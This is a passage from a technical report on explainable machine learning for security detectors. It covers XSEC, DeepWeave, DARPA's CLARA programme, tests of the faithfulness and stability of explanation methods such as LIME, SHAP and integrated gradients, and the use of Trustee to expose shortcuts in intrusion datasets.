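The similarity score is

s = log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

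where d is the distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.01, a perfect match scores 4.6, a distance of 1 scores 0.68 and a distance of 3 scores 0.10. There are ten prototypes per class, and the masks and prototypes stay fixed after training.

XSEC explains a decision by taking the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class, usually three, and adding up their masks, weighted by similarity. Suppose the three highest similarity scores are 4, 2 and 1. The first mask keeps packet count and packet length, the second keeps packet length and duration, and the third keeps only duration. Packet length then gets 4 + 2 = 6, packet count gets 4, and duration gets 2 + 1 = 3.

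Training minimises a sum of five penalties:

L = λ₀L(error) + λ₁L(size) + λ₂L(distance) + λ₃L(binary) + λ₄L(overlap)

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The size penalty grows with the number of features the masks keep, and the distance penalty pulls each training case towards a prototype of its own class. The binary penalty pushes every mask entry towards zero or one, because half of a feature's value would mean little to an analyst. The overlap penalty discourages masks from keeping the same features. The λ's set the balance between the penalties, which can be delicate. When Shreekumar and colleagues removed the overlap penalty on the phishing data, every mask became empty and every feature got an importance of zero.

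During this stage, a match with a prototype raises the score of the prototype's class with a weight of 1 and lowers the scores of other classes with a weight of −0.5. A second stage adjusts only these weights and shrinks those linking prototypes to other classes toward zero, so that a prediction depends mainly on resemblance to the predicted class's own prototypes.

The table compares the accuracy of XSEC and the best of several other neural networks, and lists how long each method took to explain all the test cases.

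| Dataset | XSEC accuracy | Best other network | XSEC time | Integrated gradients time | SHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 3.4 s | 10.9 s | 402 s |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% | 1.4 s | 10.6 s | 43 s |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.47% | 4.6 s | 27.6 s | 294 s |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 96.56% | 6.6 s | 21.2 s | 1,872 s |
| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 100.00% | 5.2 s | 13.5 s | 171 s |

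XSEC was less accurate on every dataset, by between 0.08 and 2.6 percentage points. These differences understate the effect on a security team, which also has to deal with false alarms. XSEC flagged 7.1% of legitimate websites as phishing, compared with 3.1% for the most accurate network. At those rates, a service that checks 100,000 legitimate sites a day would get 7,100 false alarms instead of 3,100. Doubling the number of prototypes raised accuracy on phishing to 95.3% but made the explanations less faithful.

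Shreekumar and colleagues tested faithfulness by changing either the features that an explanation named or all the others, and checking whether this affected the prediction as expected. XSEC did better than LIME and SHAP overall. When the test kept the named features and randomised the rest, XSEC had the best results on three of the five datasets. Some of this lead may come from the model's design, since XSEC ignores any feature that all its masks leave out, so randomising such a feature cannot change the prediction. Occlusion did best when the test randomised the named features.

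XSEC's other advantages hold against some methods but not others. SHAP's explanations were sparser than XSEC's on all five datasets, concentrating importance on fewer features, and simple gradient-based saliency maps were faster on all five. XSEC always gives the same explanation for the same input and trained model, as do integrated gradients and occlusion, whereas two runs of LIME shared between 12% and 56% of their ten most important features. These results don't show whether XSEC would give the same explanation after retraining.

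XSEC's explanation is also less direct than it looks. The final layer receives only the similarity scores, so every prediction depends on the prototypes. But the encoder mixes the features in a mask before the comparison, and the explanation weights them all equally, including any that don't affect the encoder's output.

### DeepWeave: a neural network joined to rules

DeepWeave, an intrusion detector from Delft University of Technology, uses written rules as part of its decision (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026, *DEEPWEAVE*). A program finds the rules by looking for features whose values differ between an attack and harmless traffic. It sets thresholds at extreme percentiles of the harmless traffic and combines up to three conditions into a rule. If the network changes, its owner can recalculate the thresholds from new harmless traffic and keep the rules' logic.

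The program then tests each rule on separate traffic and assigns it a role. A "sufficient" rule may identify an attack on its own. At least 90% of its alarms are real, and it matches at most 1.5% of harmless traffic. A broader "helper" rule catches at least 35% of an attack and matches at most 5% of harmless traffic. A "disqualifier" rules a class out.

DeepWeave uses DeepProbLog, a programming language that treats the outputs of neural networks as probabilities in a logical argument. Suppose the neural network gives a port scan a probability of 0.7, a sufficient rule gives it 0.2 and a helper rule gives it 0.8, all independently. The probability that at least one rule holds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. The Guarded policy requires the neural network and at least one rule to agree, so the support for a port scan is 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.59. Anchored accepts either the sufficient rule alone or the neural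 network together with the helper rule, which gives 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.65. Safety Net accepts any of the three, which gives 0.95.

Saad and colleagues compared seven such policies. The F1 scores below are averages over the classes after training on 50 labelled examples of each attack.

| Policy | What supports an attack verdict | F1, single packets | F1, whole connections |
|---|---|---|---|
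| Hard Gate | Neural network and a rule | 0.823 | 0.838 |
| Guarded | The same, but a sufficient rule can also count against a "harmless" verdict | 0.924 | 0.849 |
| Anchored | A sufficient rule, or the neural network with helpers, unless a disqualifier applies | 0.977 | 0.833 |
| Deferred | Neural network alone if it clearly prefers one class; otherwise rules as well | 0.951 | 0.593 |
| Same-Class Boost | Neural network, with sufficient rules adding to its score | 0.644 | 0.672 |
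| Safety Net | Neural network or a rule | 0.876 | 0.703 |
| Product of Experts | Agreement between a packet network and a connection network, or a sufficient rule | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| No rules | Neural network alone | 0.632 | 0.595 |

Product of Experts needs packet and connection data together. On that combination it scored 0.867, against 0.782 for neural networks without rules.

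These gains are large, but the rules came from a bigger pool of older labelled traffic that the neural network alone did not have. The comparison therefore shows the value of reusing old knowledge more than an ability to learn from 50 examples. With plenty of labels, the advantage over conventional models disappears. On packets, a random forest reached 0.995 with 5,000 examples per attack, against 0.985 for Anchored. On connections, another tree ensemble scored 0.936 with 10,000 examples, against 0.925 for the best policies.

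The rules also needed human attention. Saad and colleagues manually removed those that depended on known quirks of the datasets. In a single trial of fully automatic rule-making, rules derived from traffic scored 0.43, compared with 0.84 for the existing set. Rules proposed by two AI systems scored 0.77 (Codex) and 0.70 (Claude).

Saad and colleagues could trace every attack alert they examined to at least one named rule. Guarded guarantees this because it cannot raise an alert without a rule. Under Anchored, sufficient rules alone accounted for about three quarters of alerts, and the rest combined a helper rule with the neural network. The packet version could have raised alerts from the neural network alone, but never did. Deferred and Safety Net do not guarantee a named rule for every alert, since both let the neural network decide by itself.

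A named rule is only part of the reason for many of these alerts. In the connection data, the share of alerts based on sufficient rules alone fell from 84.5% with five labelled examples per attack to 46.3% with 500, as the neural network became more useful. The rest depended partly on a number from an ordinary neural network, which the rule does not explain. The helper rules were also less reliable. The one for bots (infected machines under an attacker's control) was right in only 59% of its alerts.

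### CLARA: the defence version

DARPA wants to apply the same idea to much larger systems. Its CLARA programme, announced in February 2026, aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can check a system's conclusions by logical proof. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), most companies instead attach reasoning tools to a finished language model, which gives only limited assurance. The intended uses include logistics, wargaming and the "kill web", the network of sensors, commanders and weapons that finds and attacks targets. Grosof, who manages the programme, cites DeepProbLog as evidence that machine learning and automated reasoning can be combined.

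The first of CLARA's two technical areas is for new methods that must prove every output and make no more errors than the best existing systems. A person must be able to open an explanation one level at a time, with no more than about ten items at each step. Computing time must not grow exponentially with the amount of knowledge in the system. The first phase requires at least one kind of machine learning and one kind of reasoning, and the second phase adds another kind of machine learning. The second technical area is for a software library that makes the different teams' tools work together, which DARPA will test in hackathons.

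The awards are small by defence standards. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that each project can receive up to $2 million for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. DARPA (2026) planned to start on June 22, 2026, so the first phase should end around September 2027. No test results are public yet.

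One of Grosof's examples is a built-in rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Anyone can read that rule, and software can prove that a decision complies with it. But the system first has to detect the bus, probably by using a neural network to analyse an image. If the network fails to detect it, the decision will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

### A readable reason can be a bad one

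XSEC's intrusion detector relied heavily on a feature called minimum time to live. The sender of a packet sets its time to live, and each router along the way reduces it by one. In the training data, most harmless connections had a minimum of 31, while attacks often had higher values, such as 254. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is specific to the dataset. It probably reflects the operating systems and layout of the laboratory network where the data was recorded. An attacker can also change the value easily. XSEC classified one harmless connection as malicious largely because its value was 254.

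The explanation put this feature among the top three in the two correct decisions that Shreekumar and colleagues examined. LIME and SHAP ranked it between 8th and 31st for an ordinary network's decisions on the same connections. The ordinary network may have depended on it less. Either way, an analyst reading XSEC's output would see the feature immediately, but would need to know how networks work to recognise it as a problem.

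DeepWeave has similar weaknesses. Its sufficient rule for bots requires destination port 8080, and 90% of the rule's alerts were correct on the test data. But the attacker chooses which port a bot uses to contact its controller, so switching ports would defeat the rule. The rule for password guessing requires port 21 or 22, which is more defensible because the attacker has to use the port the victim's login service listens on. Saad and colleagues warn that port values may not carry over to other networks. Still, when they moved DeepWeave from office traffic to traffic from internet-connected devices without retraining, it did 14% better than the neural network alone.

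The tests of DeepWeave's explanations also need careful reading. Across five training runs, DeepWeave chose the same rule for 96.4% of connections, while SHAP chose the same top feature for only 18.8%. But DeepWeave had only a few rules to choose from for each attack, all fixed in advance, whereas SHAP ranked 79 features. In another test, disabling the conditions in DeepWeave's explanation cut the probability of the original verdict to 0.11, while disabling SHAP's top ten features left it at 0.77. That test used Guarded, which requires a rule for every attack verdict, so disabling the rule's conditions was almost certain to cause a large drop. A fairer test would check whether the explanation also shows what the neural half contributed.

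### Where this approach fits

Built-in explanations suit tables of features that experts understand, especially when labels are scarce and the organisation has older data or written rules to draw on. Intrusion detection from connection records is a good candidate. A sensible first step is to train a readable model and a conventional one on the same data, then compare their false alarms on traffic from another network. If the difference is small, the readable model is the better choice, because a network engineer can remove rules that depend on quirks of one network or on values an attacker can change. Speed may also matter, as DeepWeave took about 0.28 milliseconds to classify each connection, 12 times as long as a tree ensemble, although both first needed about 0.33 milliseconds to assemble the connection from packets.

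XSEC is poorly suited to raw program files because its masks always keep the same positions in the input, and the 40,000th byte of one program is unrelated to the 40,000th byte of another. For Windows malware, Shreekumar and colleagues instead used extracted features, which they reduced from 2,381 to 100. Keeping 500 features raised accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% but made the explanations less faithful and harder to read.

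Fixed positions are also a problem for imagery, since a vehicle can appear anywhere in the frame. Other prototype networks avoid this by comparing patches of an image with patches from training pictures. However, two patches that the network represents internally as similar may not look alike to a person. A model can instead recognise named parts first, such as a turret or tracks, and then classify the vehicle from those, but this usually requires people to label the parts in thousands of images.

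Organisations can rarely rebuild a large language model to give its own reasons. Most buy or download a finished model, and its answers do not fall into a short list of classes that prototypes or rules could cover. An organisation can still restrict an agent with readable rules, such as one that stops it from deleting files without approval. Such a rule explains why the software blocked an action, but not why the model attempted it.

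## Checking whether an explanation is faithful and stable

A feature-attribution method returns a number for every input feature, whether or not the numbers accurately describe the model. Developers have no known correct explanation to compare them with, so they test explanations indirectly by changing the input, the model or the random seed and checking whether the explanation or the score responds as expected.

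Warnecke and colleagues drew up six criteria for assessing explanations in security work, which Nadeem and colleagues recommend as a starting point. An explanation should identify features that affect the decision, include only a few of them, be available for every input, stay the same on every run, take little time to compute and resist manipulation. Warnecke and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two detect Android malware, one from a table of extracted features and the other from raw instructions. The third detects malicious PDF files, and the fourth detects vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code. The table gives averages over the four networks.

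| Method | Score left as top features go (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Top features shared between runs | Works on every input | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 100% | Yes | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 100% | Yes | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 35% | No | 0.21 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 100% | Yes | 0.005 |
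| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 29% | No | 180 |
| SHAP (output-only form) | 0.823 | 0.757 | 28% | No | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for people without access to the model's weights. The table leaves out resistance to manipulation. An adversary can influence what an explanation shows, and none of the six methods is immune to this.

### Removing the top features

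If an explanation is right, taking away the features it ranks highest should change the model's score quickly. Warnecke and colleagues call their version of this test descriptive accuracy:

DAₖ = f(x with its k highest-ranked features set to zero)

Here f is the score for the class that the model originally predicted. Suppose a classifier gives a file a malware score of 0.98. Removing the top three features of one explanation, one after another, lowers the score to 0.70, 0.35 and 0.10. For another explanation, the scores are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90. Only the first explanation includes features that the classifier depends on. The table's first column gives the remaining score averaged over many values of k.

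Results differed widely between the four networks, which the averages don't show. On the detector that reads raw instructions, the remaining score was about 0.50 for integrated gradients and LRP and at least 0.86 for every other method. On the vulnerability finder, LIME did as well as integrated gradients.

Sparsity measures how many features have a score near zero once the scores are scaled to between −1 and 1. Analysts can only look into a handful of features, so a sparse explanation saves them work. It can still be wrong. A method that always selected the same three irrelevant features would be very sparse, so measures of sparsity and faithfulness are only useful together.

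One of the programs in the study copies 100 characters into a space meant for 50. It fills a block of memory using the function wmemset, then copies the block using memmove. Integrated gradients highlighted wmemset as the reason the network flagged the program. LIME highlighted memmove and counted wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would probably find LIME's answer more plausible, because the overflow happens during the copying, but that doesn't show which function the network relied on. To find out, a developer has to remove each one and run the network again.

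Other researchers measure the correlation between the size of each feature's attribution and the drop in probability when that feature changes, where 1 is perfect. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reports average correlations across several security models of 0.78 for integrated gradients, 0.22 for LIME and 0.17 for SHAP. These results agree fairly well with the removal results above.

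### Randomising the model

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a developer replaces them with random numbers, an explanation that describes the network should change completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute the explanation for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the explanation again.
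3. Do the same for the layer before it, and continue back to the first layer.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original. One measure is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on a large photograph classifier and on smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse saliency map from the last convolutional layer of an image network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

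For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and randomised models' maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, the maps remained similar, and the map for one photograph still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised many layers. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the reference, so with a black reference the image remains visible in the map even if the gradient is noise. DeepLIFT and LRP often approximate the same product. In surveillance imagery, a saliency map that neatly outlines a truck is therefore weak evidence that the detector has learned anything about trucks.

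The same effect probably matters for malware tables, where most entries are zero. If an app has 50 of several thousand possible features, integrated gradients with a reference of zeros can assign importance only to those 50, so the explanation of a random network would overlap somewhat with that of the trained one. Developers who run the test on such data should compare the signs and order of the importance scores for the features that are present, as well as count how many features appear in both explanations.

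A second test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. The developer trains another network on the shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of the training examples right, which it can only do by memorising them. This network does no better than guessing on new data. If its explanations look like those of the properly trained network, the explanation method is not reflecting what the properly trained network learned about the task. This test should also work for tree ensembles, which have no layers to randomise. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors.

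Warnecke and colleagues included neither test among their criteria. Bhusal and colleagues did include weight randomisation, but their figures for it are hard to use. They define the result as the correlation between the old and new explanations, which should be low, but then treat high values as good.

Both tests take little effort compared with the harm a useless method can do, but an outside auditor needs the supplier's help to run them. They can only rule a method out, because an explanation that changes when the weights change depends on the model in some way but may still describe it badly.

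### Repeating the run

LIME, LEMNA and the output-only form of SHAP use randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same file can give different answers. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times and measured what share of the top ten features recurred, or of the top 50 for the network that reads raw instructions. None of the three methods reached 50% on any network. On the raw instructions, LIME's runs shared on average only about two of the top 50 features, and SHAP's shared fewer than one.

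Part of the problem may be that Warnecke and colleagues used only 500 copies for LIME and LEMNA, which is very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions. A developer can increase the number until the top features settle, but this takes longer. Shreekumar and colleagues compared two random seeds and found much better agreement on network intrusion data than on malware. For the sampling methods, the overlap was 0.42 to 0.74 on network intrusion and 0.12 to 0.38 on PDF malware.

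Methods that use no random numbers always score 100% on repeatability. One of them, guided backpropagation, gives the same map regardless of the network's weights, so repeatability is not evidence of faithfulness.

A related check is to change the input slightly and see whether the explanation changes a lot. If the model's score also changes, the explanation should change too, so the result is hard to interpret. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors for connected devices, avoids this by accepting a changed record only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence that the record is an attack moves by no more than 0.05. It also changes only selected continuous features of the traffic, such as durations, and bases the size of the changes on ordinary variation in the data.

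Some explanation methods fail completely on certain inputs. To fit a useful line, LIME, LEMNA and SHAP need some altered copies of the input that the model puts in the other class. Deleting features from a harmless Android app hardly ever makes the model call it malware, because few features make an app look malicious compared with the many that make it look harmless. Warnecke and colleagues found that having about 5% of the copies in the other class could be enough in some cases, but only 31% of the harmless apps in the larger Android collection reached that level. For one app, SHAP returned a list of zeros. Analysts would notice this problem mostly when investigating why a detector had let an app through.

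### Comparing methods

An obvious check is to explain the same decision with a second method, and the two explanations often disagree. Bhusal and colleagues trained a network to flag abnormal sequences of events in a large file system's logs, then explained one alarm with seven methods. Plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and DeepLIFT gave most weight to the first event, in which the system receives a block of data. Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion gave most weight to an event in which a process terminates. On one intrusion dataset, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.14 between LIME's and SHAP's explanations of the same neural network, so the two rankings were, if anything, slightly opposed.

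Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may compare the input with different references and so measure different things. A developer should first check which reference each method uses.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption, because they can then make the same mistake. El-Mahmoud and colleagues gave integrated gradients and DeepLIFT the same kind of reference, a training record near the detector's decision threshold. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of more than 0.91 on two datasets and 0.97 on a third. Both methods also used the same neural network and work backwards from its output. A bad reference will distort both explanations in the same way. Agreement between LIME and SHAP has the same weakness when both fill in missing features with impossible values.

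Expert judgement also can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the network. Bhusal and colleagues showed the log explanations to a security specialist with over ten years of experience, who said that the terminating process should have come first and that the received block should not have been included. The specialist was judging the logs, and the network may still have relied on the received block.

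Their results for a PDF malware detector show how this can go wrong. Occlusion scored well on faithfulness, at 0.68, but Bhusal and colleagues judged its explanations poor because they missed well-known signs of malware, such as the amount of JavaScript. Occlusion ranked the time zone of the document's creation date as the most important feature. However, Warnecke and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a very similar detector and also found the time zone among the most important features. The detectors may actually use the time zone, in which case its high ranking was correct and revealed a fault in the model.

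### Timing the explanation

Developers should time the whole procedure on their own data, including any altered copies, because one slow case can account for most of a published average. LEMNA's 180 seconds in the table, for example, comes almost entirely from the detector that reads raw instructions. Shreekumar and colleagues also timed xNIDS, an explanation method made for intrusion detectors. It took about two hours to explain a set of test connections that integrated gradients explained in 28 seconds.

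### Domain blindness

All these checks take for granted that the model's answers to altered inputs are meaningful. In network traffic they often aren't, because the fields of a connection record constrain one another. El-Mahmoud and colleagues wrote these constraints down as four kinds of rule:

- Each field has allowed values. A packet count cannot be negative.
- Some fields have a fixed order. The largest packet is at least as big as the average packet, which is at least as big as the smallest.
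- The protocol switches some fields off. A connection that does not use TCP has no TCP-only flags.
- Some fields follow from others by arithmetic. The range of packet lengths is the largest minus the smallest.

Records that obey every rule form the "rule-valid set". An explanation method is domain-blind if the model's answers to records outside this set can change the explanation. All the methods above can be domain-blind because they alter fields without regard to the rules.

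The study proves that an explanation method that queries only rule-valid records must give the same explanation for any two intrusion detectors that agree on every possible connection, even if they differ on impossible ones, such as a UDP connection with TCP flags. Two such detectors would be indistinguishable in service. In the proof, the method's first query is the same for both detectors and returns the same answer, so its second query is also the same, and so on to the end. If the method uses random numbers, both runs must use the same ones for the result to hold.

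Two detectors that give the same scores on every possible record can still get different explanations if the explanation method also tests them on impossible records. For example, LIME might add TCP flags to a UDP connection. If this raises only one detector's score, LIME might mark the flags as important to that detector, even though no real UDP connection could trigger the difference. The probability that the two explanations differ is at most the probability that the method tests at least one impossible record.

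Methods that use gradients need a stricter condition, because two detectors can give identical scores to every valid record and still have different gradients. For example, let v be the number of TCP flags on a UDP connection. UDP has no TCP flags, so v is always zero. Suppose two otherwise identical detectors differ only in that the first ignores v and the second adds v to its score. They give the same scores to all real UDP traffic, but the gradient with respect to v is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

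El-Mahmoud and colleagues then compared standard explanation methods with versions that take the rules into account. They used four public intrusion datasets and tested a neural network and two ensembles of decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. The table shows LIME's results for the standard and rule-aware versions. Repeatability is the Jaccard overlap, the number of top features that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. Faithfulness is the correlation between the size of the attributions and the fall in the score when average values replace the top features.

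| Dataset and measure | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, repeatability | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, repeatability | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15, repeatability | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, repeatability | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |
| NSL-KDD, faithfulness | −0.05 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.14 → 0.38 |
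| CIC-IDS-2017, faithfulness | 0.50 → −0.05 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15, faithfulness | 0.19 → −0.14 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, faithfulness | 0.49 → −0.30 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.31 → −0.07 |

Standard LIME was perfectly repeatable in six of the 12 settings, covering all three detectors on two datasets. With rule-aware copies, the average score for those six fell to 0.575. If each list had ten features, about seven would be in common. A developer who relied on the standard test would have concluded that LIME was completely stable on these detectors.

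In the other six settings, adding the rules raised LIME's average repeatability from 0.31 to 0.58. The rule-aware version was about equally repeatable in both groups of settings, while standard LIME was either perfect or poor depending on the dataset. This suggests that standard LIME's repeatability depended more on the artificial copies than on the detectors, although the study did not record enough about the copies to show why.

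LIME's faithfulness score changed sign in five of 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network, and four of the five changes were from positive to negative. The ranking of methods for the neural network also changed. With the standard versions, the average scores were 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME. With the rule-aware versions, SHAP stayed first at 0.62, but DeepLIFT (0.54) moved ahead of integrated gradients (0.43), and LIME fell to −0.07.

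SHAP ranked first in this study but last in Warnecke and colleagues' tests. The studies used different data, different ways of removing features and probably different forms of SHAP, so the results don't contradict each other, but they mean that a published ranking is a poor guide to which method will work on another detector.

The study has several limits. The LIME results do not separate the effect of the new sampling from that of the corrected fields. El-Mahmoud and colleagues could enforce the rules fully only for LIME and for one form of SHAP. For the other methods they only chose more realistic references or background data, so the model may still be queried with some impossible records. Obeying the rules is also a low standard, because a record can satisfy them all and still be one that no real packets would produce. The rule-aware LIME also picks each copy's protocol from the whole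 training set, so many copies of a UDP connection may use TCP and be too different from the original to count as its neighbours.

The study didn't count how often the standard methods broke the rules. It also leaves out error bars, the random seeds, the data splits and the number of top features compared. The theorem doesn't depend on any of this, but the sizes of the changes need confirmation. The extra realism slowed LIME from roughly 0.1 seconds per explanation to about 1.7.

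### When removal tests mislead

The theorem also implies that if removing features creates impossible records, the faithfulness score depends partly on how the model treats traffic it will never see. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' faithfulness test has this weakness, because replacing a connection's largest packet size with the dataset average can make it smaller than the connection's mean packet size. The negative scores for rule-aware LIME could therefore mean that its explanations of the neural network are bad, or that the test gives higher scores to explanations that describe the network's behaviour on impossible traffic. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it didn't check whether the test records obeyed the rules.

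Even with realistic replacements, the result depends on the exact question. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures:

- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the named features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the named features are removed. Higher is better.
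- Infidelity makes many small changes to the input, uses the attributions to predict how much each will move the score, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, the first two can disagree about a hypothetical malware classifier that gives a file a score of 0.90 because of a suspicious string, code injection and contact with a new domain. One explanation names only the string, and another names only code injection.

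| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious string | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Code injection | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The string is the better explanation by sufficiency because it is strong evidence alone, but code injection is better by comprehensiveness because the other two features nearly make up for the string's absence. Shanklin and colleagues argue that people must justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation. An analyst deciding whether the evidence on the screen supports an alert seems to need sufficiency. A developer who plans to delete a feature from the model needs comprehensiveness, which would show here that deleting the string hardly matters.

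Removal tests can also favour methods that work by removal. Occlusion deletes a feature and records the drop in the model's score. This is almost the same calculation as the test, which partly explains occlusion's good results.

A developer can avoid testing on impossible records by deleting the supposedly unimportant features from the training data, training a new model and measuring how much accuracy drops. El-Mahmoud and colleagues removed about 90% of the input features this way, using rankings from rule-aware integrated gradients, and the typical loss was 0.9 points of F1. But this tests whether the remaining features carry enough information to detect attacks, and the original model may have used others.

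Planting a feature in the training data is the closest a developer can get to knowing the correct explanation in advance. The developer adds an artificial mark to some of the training examples, all with the same label, and trains a model on the data. If adding the mark to new inputs changes the model's decision, the developer knows that the mark caused the change, and a faithful explanation must identify the mark as the cause. Nadeem and colleagues describe a study that tested saliency maps on images in this way. A method that can't find the mark is not worth using on that kind of model. Even a method that finds it may miss subtler patterns in real data, because planted marks are usually simpler and stronger.

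## Finding and correcting shortcuts learned from flawed data

According to Nadeem and colleagues, developers who use explanations to check security models mostly look for shortcuts. A faithful explanation can show that a detector relies on a certain field. Only someone who knows how attacks work and where the data came from can judge whether the field has anything to do with attacks. The search therefore alternates between computing and expert judgement:

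1. Explain many decisions, including correct ones. A shortcut gives the right answer on most of the test data, so a review of the errors alone will miss it.
2. Summarise the explanations for the whole model, for example by averaging each feature's contribution for each class.
3. Ask an expert which of the top features could be neither a cause nor a consequence of an attack.
4. Test the suspicion by changing the feature in real records, or by removing it and retraining the model.
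5. Correct the data or the model.
6. Retest on data from another source. Records from the original source contain the same shortcut, so they can't show whether the correction worked.

The summary in step 2 depends heavily on how the developer produces it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested set-ups that each combined a model with an explanation method, comparing 66 pairs of them on four intrusion datasets. The average overlap between two set-ups' lists of their top five features was 0.17 to 0.32, or roughly two features in common. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between the models, which can use different features. Still, a developer should collect suspect features from more than one explanation method.

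### Trustee: a small tree that imitates the whole model

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, combined the first two steps in a tool called Trustee. It fits one decision tree to the behaviour of an entire model, and needs only a dataset and the ability to query the model. With the settings that Jacobs and colleagues suggest as a starting point, it works like this:

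1. Run the black-box model on the dataset, and use its answers as the labels in place of the true ones.
2. Draw a random 30% of the records and train a decision tree on part of them.
3. Find the remaining records in the sample on which the tree and the model disagree. Add these to the dataset again, so that later trees see more of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keep the tree that imitates the model best.
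5. Prune this tree to the ten branches that classify the most records.
6. Do all of this ten times, and keep the tree that agrees most often with the other nine.

The last step guards against choosing a misleading tree produced by an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the tool 50 times without this step, a few of the trees agreed with the others on only about 80% of records.

Trustee measures fidelity as the F1 score of the tree's answers, counting the model's answers as the truth. Suppose the model calls 100 connections attacks, and the tree flags 98 of these and four others. The fidelity is 2 × 98 / (2 × 98 + 4 + 2), or 0.97. Copying the model's mistakes doesn't lower the tree's score, since its purpose is to describe the model.

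Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models whose code and data were available. One was a neural network that uses the first 784 bytes of a session to distinguish VPN traffic from other traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%, but a decision tree that checked only three bytes reproduced all of its decisions. The recordings of ordinary traffic all included an Ethernet header, while about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so the same byte position held different information in the two file formats. Byte 49, for example, was usually the protocol number in VPN sessions and part of a hardware address in the others. The network could therefore classify nearly all sessions correctly by detecting the file format.

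To test this, Jacobs and colleagues replaced the three bytes in VPN sessions with values from ordinary sessions. According to the tree, the network should then have misclassified every VPN session, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell only when they altered longer stretches, to 0.856 with 32 bytes, 0.734 with 64 and 0.398 with 128. They concluded that the network could also use other shortcuts. The tree had perfect fidelity, but it described just one of several rules that fit the data equally well. Fidelity measures only whether two models' outputs match on the records tested, so it doesn't establish faithfulness.

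The second case was a random forest that recognises 13 attacks in the popular public dataset CIC-IDS-2017. In one of them, Heartbleed, an attacker asks a server to repeat a short message but overstates its length, and the server fills the gap with data from its memory. The test data contained as few as three Heartbleed examples, which the tree picked out by the size of the server's largest packet. Timing distinguished them almost as well, because the people who generated the attacks had never closed the connection between messages. Jacobs and colleagues made 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool and closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest missed all of them, although their packets were about as large as the old ones and the tree's first rule would have caught them. As in the first case, the tree led to a real fault but wrongly predicted how the forest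 would classify new data.

The third model, nPrintML, turns the header bits of a connection's first five packets into 4,480 features. It reached an F1 of 0.999 on the same dataset. The top branches of its tree tested single bits of the time to live, the field XSEC also relied on. In this dataset, the attacks came from outside the recorded network and the harmless traffic from inside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine that sets the initial time to live to 64, and one type came from a Windows machine that sets it to 128.

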